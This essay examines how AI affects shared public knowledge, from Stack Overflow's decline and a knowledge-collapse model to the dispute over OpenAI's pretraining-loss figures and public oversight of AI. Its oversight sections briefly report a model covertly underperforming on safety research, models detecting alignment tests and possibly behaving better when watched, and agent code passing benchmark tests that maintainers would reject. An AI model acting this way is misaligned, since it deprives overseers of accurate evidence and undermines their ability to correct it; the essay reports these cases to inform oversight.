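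The steepest fall is at Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. According to PPC Land, it received 1,442 new questions in July 2026, 99 percent fewer than at its 2014 peak. AI did not start this decline. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* shows that the number of questions peaked long before generative AI, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates a faster decline to June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Many newcomers also found the site unwelcoming. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49 percent met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score.

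Still, people asked more than 1.3 million questions a year until 2022, and the number began to drop rapidly as soon as ChatGPT came out, so AI probably turned a slow decline into a collapse.

At first Stack Overflow seemed to be keeping its most valuable questions. Research by Neha Sharma, described in Knowledge at Wharton, found that programmers took routine questions to AI tools and brought new kinds of problem to the site. The share of questions of a previously unseen kind rose by 8.6 percentage points within four months of ChatGPT's release and was 40.9 percent after seven months. But by July 2026 the site was getting so few questions of any kind that the number about new kinds of problem must have fallen steeply too. Programmers may be solving those problems privately with AI, in which case nobody else can find the solutions or point out their errors.

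### A model of knowledge collapse

Peterson argued in 2024 that reliance on AI narrows public knowledge, as *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) recounts. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a detailed model in which a community can end up knowing nothing even when everyone acts sensibly and the AI gives good advice.

The model separates general knowledge, such as how measles spreads, from knowledge of one case, such as why this child has a rash. A doctor who investigates the rash learns about the child and also a little about measles, which other doctors can use. She does it for her patient, though, and takes no account of the benefit to her colleagues. The trouble then develops in four steps:

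1. An AI system tells the doctor what is probably wrong with the child, so she investigates less.
2. Doctors who investigate less add less to general knowledge.
3. The world keeps changing, so older general knowledge goes out of date.
4. With less general knowledge to interpret what she finds, the doctor gains less from investigating the next case, so she investigates even less.

Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock of general knowledge by its precision, which is high when people's remaining uncertainty is low. With a drift that stands for how much the world changes between periods, the rule is

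1/(next stock) = 1/(present stock + new contributions) + drift.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the drift is 0.1 and the stock starts at 5. If doctors contribute 5 in each period, the right-hand side is 1/10 + 0.1, or 0.2, so the stock stays at 5. The table compares this with two cases in which AI leads doctors to contribute only 2 at first. Contributions stay at 2 in one case, while in the other they always equal 0.08 times the square of the stock, so they shrink as it does.

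| Period | Contributions stay at 5 | Contributions drop to 2 and stay there | Contributions drop to 2 and keep shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Long run | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0 |

When contributions hold steady at 2, the stock levels off, because each change in the world removes less from a smaller stock. Maintaining a stock of 5 takes contributions of 5, but maintaining a stock of 1 takes only about 0.11. When contributions keep shrinking, the stock keeps shrinking too, because contributions are always a little too small to maintain what is left.

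So a drop in effort makes the community less well informed, but knowledge collapses only if effort keeps falling. In the full model, this can happen when the AI's advice is accurate enough and people respond to good advice by sharply cutting their effort. More accurate AI therefore helps people up to a point, beyond which it can harm them in the long run.

### What prevents collapse

The result depends heavily on what people do when they no longer need to investigate. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that professional norms, curiosity or institutional duties may keep them investigating. A paediatrician whose state requires her to report measles cases will keep reporting them whatever a chatbot tells her. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the people in each period of the model are identical and that generations never overlap.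 Real communities have older members who can teach what they know even when finding it out is no longer worth the effort for younger ones.

Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, but they relax this in an extension where AI generates some, though not well enough to replace human work entirely. In that version, general knowledge can still fall a long way, but not to zero. They also find that better ways of pooling what people learn always help. Stack Overflow existed to pool what programmers learned, so its loss is more worrying than the number of programmers affected would suggest.

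The policy they derive is rather drastic. In the MIT Stone Center's summary, governments would first impose a moratorium on agentic AI, meaning systems that give personal recommendations or act on them, until public knowledge recovered. They would then permanently cap the AI's accuracy. It would be hard to explain to the parent why her chatbot had deliberately been made worse at recognising a dangerous rash. Someone would also have to know roughly where the tipping point is, and they can't learn that from a model with stylised doctors.

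Other models suggest milder remedies. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that several AI systems trained on local or specialised data improve learning, and that replacing them with one global system worsens it in at least one respect. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and colleagues, 2026) examines AI that gets worse because it trains on its own output. In this model, the harm depends on how badly the AI degrades and how much reason people have to do the work without it.

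*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* describes simulations by Collins and colleagues (2026) in which people escape the trap by learning for themselves whenever an answer copied from the AI fails. This plausibly describes programmers, whose code crashes when the answer is wrong. It fits the parent much less well, because she would probably never discover that a chatbot had misled her about vaccines and autism.

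### Whether payments can replace visits

If AI companies paid for the material they use, newspapers and volunteer sites might not need so many visits. Reddit has a data-sharing agreement with Google and is among the sources that Google's summaries cite most. But according to Agarwal and Sen, Reddit's shareholders are still suing the company over visits they believe it lost to the summaries.

Most publishers have less to bargain with than Reddit, and they can lose readers if they refuse to supply AI companies. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that publishers lost about 7 percent of their total traffic within six weeks of blocking AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. One possible reason is that chatbots then mentioned those publishers less. Stronach reports in *Study* that Google plans to test controls in Britain that let publishers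 keep their pages out of its AI summaries. The competition lawyer Tim Cowen objected that this "doesn't provide a mechanism for monetisation."

Even a fair licensing fee also wouldn't replace the readers who visit a page and sometimes notice mistakes and report them. A statistician who could spot a wrong figure for vaccine side effects, for example, can't report it if she never sees the page.

### Readers who check, newsrooms that use AI and facts that AI finds

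Some chatbot users visit sources to check them. According to The Decoder, 44 percent of those who click through to news say they do so to verify the story, and 43 percent to find out about the source. People who arrive from search engines or social media give these reasons less often. Visitors who come to check are the most likely to notice when a source and a summary disagree. However, the Reuters Institute classes 38 percent of chatbot news users as "news lovers", compared with 22 percent of everyone surveyed, so people who start using chatbots later may check less.

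Publishers can also offer AI answers themselves. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a test of AI search on the *Washington Post*'s site in October and November 2024. For 10,922 of the 37,561 readers, an AI answer citing up to five *Post* articles appeared above the usual results. The answers spread readers' attention over a wider range of stories and increased the information they had in common. This serves the newspaper better than a Google summary because the reader is already on its site, but it helps only publishers whose sites people still visit directly.

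AI may make reporting cheaper too. The Reuters Institute says news organisations now use it in much of their newsgathering and production, but that doesn't show whether they establish more facts than before. Grok spread Factnameh's findings about the Minab school in 17 languages, which helped readers but may not have earned the fact-checkers any money.

The collapse model assumes that AI adds no general knowledge, and the most direct objection is that AI can discover things. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite its role in helping scientists design new proteins, so the assumption already fails in some fields. Discovery of this kind works best where a laboratory or a computer can test the result. But AI cannot work out from existing text how many children in a county caught measles last week unless someone has tested the children and recorded the results.

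### Local reporting, official statistics and courts

Local reporters, statistical agencies and courts are especially important for settling disputes because they produce facts that other people argue from. There is little direct evidence of how AI affects them, but some depend more than others on people visiting their websites.

Local newspapers look the most exposed. They depend on readers and advertisers, and a small paper may be the only organisation that sends anyone to a school board meeting. But their losses are hard to attribute to AI. Reach, a British company that owns many local papers, said that its traffic from Google Discover, a personalised feed of articles, fell by 46 percent in the second half of 2025. The Reuters Institute reports that Reach's chief executive blamed Google's preference for video and users' own posts rather than AI answers.

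Taxes pay for official statistics, so an agency loses no income when people read its figures in an AI summary. AI may make government sources more prominent. In Pew Research Center's browsing study, government websites made up 6 percent of the links in AI summaries and 2 percent of those in ordinary search results. Political pressure and the firing of statisticians are a more immediate threat to the figures. But a reader who sees only a summary may miss a note on the agency's page saying that a survey has shrunk or a definition has changed.

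Courts depend even less on web traffic to establish facts. They can compel witnesses to testify, let each side challenge the other's evidence, and hear appeals. But most people learn what a court decided from reporters. If a family sued over a vaccine injury and the only local newspaper had closed, the court would still reach a judgment, but the parent and her cousin might hear only what one of the parties posted about it.

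## What this means for public oversight of AI

Suppose two candidates for Congress want the parent's vote. One says AI is improving so fast that the government has to slow it down, and the other says the companies are exaggerating to impress investors. These claims are even harder for her to check than the ones about the vaccine. Researchers in many countries have studied vaccines and published their results, but some of the most important measurements of AI come from the few companies that build it, and nobody else can repeat them.

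### The chain behind a fact about AI

The parent relies on reporters and the candidates, who rely on organisations that test what AI systems can do, such as the nonprofit METR. These evaluators often rely on developers for access to unreleased models and for data that only the developers have. Hardwig described chains of reliance like this, but this one ends at the companies whose conduct is in dispute.

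AI now helps at every link in the chain. The parent may ask a chatbot which candidate is right. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article for Swedish readers about METR's research, carries a notice that AI wrote it and that a named person reviews it. METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates, describes how METR researchers used AI agents to examine 55 tests of AI models. It also mentions a report by Anthropic that people there add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it.

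Even people who set out to check the evaluators use AI. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) worried that a METR graph of progress in Anthropic's models framed the evidence too strongly, and had Claude Opus 5.5, itself an Anthropic model, redraw it in several ways. Nothing suggests that Claude distorted the graphs. Readers could compare them with the original but not with the underlying data, because, according to dprkay, METR "weren't allowed to share almost any" of it.

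### When AI informs the people who oversee it

In *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* (2024), the media scholar John Wihbey argues that this kind of dependence threatens the idea of *alignment*, which means making AI act according to human values. He points out that alignment assumes people get their values and knowledge at least partly from somewhere other than AI. If AI shapes them, a system that matches what people want may only be matching its own influence. Similarly, if voters learn about AI's dangers mostly from chatbots, chatbots that reassure them could win approval by shaping the opinions voters use to judge the chatbots.

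People who learn about AI from chatbots can still check some of the answers against evidence from outside AI. If an AI agent has emptied a voter's bank account, she won't find a chatbot's reassurances about AI very convincing. But she can't learn from personal experience about dangers that haven't happened yet, or about models that companies use only internally, and many of the arguments over AI are about these.

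Regulators have long depended on the companies they regulate. Bank supervisors work largely from banks' own figures, and drug regulators review trials that drug companies designed and paid for, even though company-sponsored research tends to report more favorable results. This dependence is tolerable because the law lets supervisors inspect a bank's books and drug regulators demand the underlying trial data, and executives who lie to either can go to prison. AI evaluators also get information from the companies they evaluate, but they often have access only because a company agreed to it, which matters more than the dependence itself.

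AI differs from these cases in two other ways. First, many voters could ask a chatbot whether AI needs more regulation, whereas few ask their bank whether banks do. Second, an AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. According to *Notes*, Uzay Girit and colleagues found in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of their alignment from tests of their abilities, often because something in the test looks fake. A model that recognises an alignment test might behave better during it than in ordinary use.

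Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. Researchers helped expose it by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, which they could do because anyone could get the cars. An evaluator can test a public chatbot in the same way, but not a model that its developer never releases.

### Whether chatbots favour the companies that make them

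Researchers have studied chatbots' answers about AI and its makers much less than their answers about elections. Companies could easily influence the answers about AI, since a few lines of instruction can change what a model tells people, but that is not evidence that any company has done so.

Researchers could look for favouritism by asking each company's chatbot about all the companies. Suppose OpenAI's chatbot rates OpenAI's safety record 7 out of 10 and Anthropic's 6, while Anthropic's chatbot rates OpenAI's 5 and Anthropic's 6. Each chatbot puts its own maker 1 point ahead, so the two differ by 2 points on how the companies compare. At least one of them probably favours its maker, but researchers couldn't tell which from the ratings alone.

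This comparison would miss a bias that all the chatbots share. Every AI company benefits if people think AI is powerful and its makers act responsibly, so five chatbots could give the same answer on those points without being independent sources.

### The dispute over how fast AI is improving

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that companies rarely share. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that models gain by learning to predict text, so the best way to follow AI's progress is to track how well models predict.

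*Pretraining loss* measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to the fragment that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and carries the same information.) overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's loss figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right fragment rose from about 37 percent to 40 percent to 47 percent.

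*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll reports that other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.70. At the newer rate, a company would get from 0.76 to that level in about five months. At the older rate, it would need nearly three years, which would give Congress a lot more time.

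Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. The blog's author, Zvi Mowshowitz, thinks this unlikely, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into fragments when it introduced GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for the change. A page with a total loss of 900 has an average loss of 0.9 per fragment if it is divided into 1,000 fragments, but 1.0 if it is divided into 900 longer ones, even though the model predicts the page equally well. This could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it would not explain a sharp fall in 2026 unless the method changed again.

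Others accept the bend but explain it differently. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the company was catching up, and the fast rate may not last. gw didn't claim to know this was true, but thought METR should have included it as the baseline explanation.

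Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, objected to the measure itself. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a December 4 reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised OpenAI for sharing its data, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

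*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind Kaplan's argument. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

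The first three models predicted text almost equally well, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Pachocki had proposed that companies use loss, a measure of error in predicting text, to help set common limits, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also notes Anthropic's concern that such a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

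### Who outside the companies could settle it

Part of the disagreement comes from treating several questions as one, and both of the parent's candidates could cite a real measurement. Loss at OpenAI fell faster in 2026, and Techkoll reports that METR sees a similar but less clear change at Anthropic. Yet neither ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break at that point. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer to work through a problem. This ability raises scores on these indexes, but loss doesn't measure it. An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found that progress had sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Those three mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers.

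Outsiders have also used open-weight models, which anyone can download, to test how much loss matters. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated that among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (margin of error 35 to 75 percent). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the estimate would apply to them, especially if a cap made companies put all their effort into other methods.

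The people taking part in the dispute mostly *accept* the same figures. Kaplan based part of his case on OpenAI's figures, and most critics dispute what they mean rather than the figures themselves. It is unclear whether the wider public would accept these figures from companies with so much at stake.

Accuracy is harder to judge. OpenAI measured its own models on its own code, and Anthropic used different data and units, so nobody can compare the levels of the two curves. Pachocki pointed out that publishing the record helps competitors, which is some reason to think it was published in good faith. But a steep curve may also please investors, which would be a motive to exaggerate. Outsiders estimate poorly without the companies' data. For example, Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, far fewer than outside estimates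 had assumed.

*Correctability* is higher for the interpretation than for the data. METR updated its analysis after Kaplan published, and offered an explanation for the conflicting trends on December 5, less than two weeks after its first post. Most fields of science correct themselves much more slowly. But nobody outside OpenAI can rerun OpenAI's measurements, so a mistake in them would probably stay hidden until OpenAI found it.

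An evaluator with access to both companies' models could settle the narrow question by choosing the text, keeping it secret from the companies, and calculating loss per character, so that different ways of dividing text wouldn't affect the comparison. This wouldn't show how quickly AI is becoming more useful or dangerous. Measuring that requires tests of realistic work, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities "are getting harder to measure".

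### Confidence in the government and the companies

Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that about two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too fast and 2 percent think too slowly. This doesn't settle the candidates' dispute, because a person can think the pace is too fast without believing that it has increased.

Americans also have little confidence in the institutions that would have to respond. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports the percentage of Americans who have little or no confidence in each one. Its figures for each party include independents who lean towards that party.

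| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 |

The reversal on government, like the one in trust in federal agencies, follows the change of president. Some of it could be a reasonable response to a new administration with different AI policies. The change in opinions of the companies is more surprising, because the total stayed at 59 percent while the gap between the parties grew from 1 point to 12. If people judge the companies partly by their closeness to the president, they may come to judge the companies' data that way too.

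### A president's changing statements

President Trump's remarks in autumn 2026 show how a factual question about AI can become political. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). Less than three weeks later he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

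Only the first of these is plainly a factual claim. The others are mostly about what to do, and someone can oppose regulation while thinking the danger is real. But people tend to confuse the factual question with the policy one. A supporter who hears that the fears are a hoax may dismiss METR's graph because of who seems to be worried, and an opponent may believe the graph for the same reason.

The changes in tone also suggest that the parties haven't yet settled into fixed positions the way they have on some older issues. It isn't known whether the statements changed anyone's beliefs. Pew's survey came seven months before the first statement.

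### Organised publics

So far the parent has been deciding what to believe by herself. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think research on AI and democracy focuses too much on individuals' beliefs. Much of it studies how AI could help randomly chosen citizens deliberate, or could combine many people's opinions into one. Farrell and Han argue that people mostly form their political views in groups, and that democracy depends on lasting groups that compete, bargain and expect to meet again. They use the philosopher John Dewey's idea of a *public*, a group of people who are affected by a problem, recognise it and organise to deal with it.

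The debate over how the United States should allocate donated kidneys is an example of public oversight of an algorithm. The weight the algorithm gave to age or medical history could decide who lived. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donor families won a place in it. Reaching a compromise took ten years, and most of those involved could accept it, though not everyone was happy with it.

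Their other example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres and childcare providers. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some members were furious and others approved. The coalition survived because its leaders had spent years meeting and negotiating. Its members could act together without agreeing about everything, and in 2023 they helped win a large package of social legislation.

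On this view, the parent doesn't need to understand pretraining loss herself, because she could join a parents' group that hires someone who does. The group could send that person to hearings, and it would still exist when it was time to check whether the companies had kept their promises. An organisation can also get answers that one person can't, because a company has more reason to reply to it. This would improve answerability without requiring everyone to believe the same account of AI.

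But organised groups can be wrong. Farrell and Han acknowledge that civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise. If the cousin's circle organised, it might fight for its mistaken belief about vaccines more effectively than its members would individually. The kidney debate also benefited from the algorithm's designers being able to wait ten years, whereas a leading AI model may be out of date within months. AI may also weaken groups themselves. Farrell and Han worry that campaigns will use it to send each voter a separate appeal instead of building coalitions, though they say researchers have hardly begun to study this.

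### Ways to make facts about AI easier to check

Giving evaluators better access would help most with checking the accuracy of companies' private figures. According to Faisal, Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies to verify measurements of models that nobody else can use. He would also replace a single limit on loss with three kinds of evidence: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Gaming all three would be harder than gaming loss alone. But if auditors depend on the company's permission or can't publish the data, the public has to rely on trust as much as before. Legal rights of access and a duty to publish would make auditors much more useful.

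Incident reports cover what happens outside planned tests, so they can reveal behaviour that a model doesn't show when it detects that it is being tested. dprkay links to OpenAI's report on a breach of its own infrastructure on July 19, 2026, during a security evaluation. A company that reports only when it chooses can leave out the worst cases. That is a good reason to make reporting compulsory, though compulsory reports would still miss failures that nobody noticed.

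Public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, are easier to correct because outsiders can repeat the tests and challenge the scoring. But companies can train models to do well on them, and a good score may not mean useful work. *Notes* describes a METR study of code written by AI agents that passed the automatic tests of a well-known programming benchmark. The people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of it.

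The easiest remedy is to put the same question to several unrelated AI systems. This may expose a chatbot that favors its maker, since a rival company has no reason to build the same bias into its chatbot. It helps less with errors that models from different companies share. To check a claim about the whole industry, the parent needs at least one source whose income doesn't depend on AI.

### Oversight without public agreement

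Regulation can work without public agreement on technical questions, which answers much of this worry. Most people couldn't explain how bank regulators set capital requirements or how a drug trial works, but the rules still function. Legislatures pass laws, agencies hire experts, and courts settle disputes between agencies and companies. AI regulation has begun the same way. METR's *Notes* lists a guide to rules for leading AI developers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. None of these rules had to wait for the public to agree about how fast AI is improving.

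Experts can also act before most people have heard of a problem, and they can see confidential evidence that a company would not publish. If the government had to wait for the parent to follow every argument about reinforcement learning, it would never act.

But lawmakers need good information too. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and figures Anthropic disclosed suggest this definition may miss some of the most capable models. Lawmakers can fix a bad threshold only if they know about it, and here the information came from a developer.

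Expert agencies also depend on elected politicians, who can change their leaders, their budgets and what they publish. Decades of research supported the CDC's statements about vaccines and autism, but its website still changed in November 2025. An agency for AI would have a much shorter record to defend, and it would have to win over the two-thirds of Americans who doubt the government can regulate AI effectively. The parent and her cousin can disagree about pretraining loss, but if neither minds when a president replaces the people who measure it, the measurements may not last.
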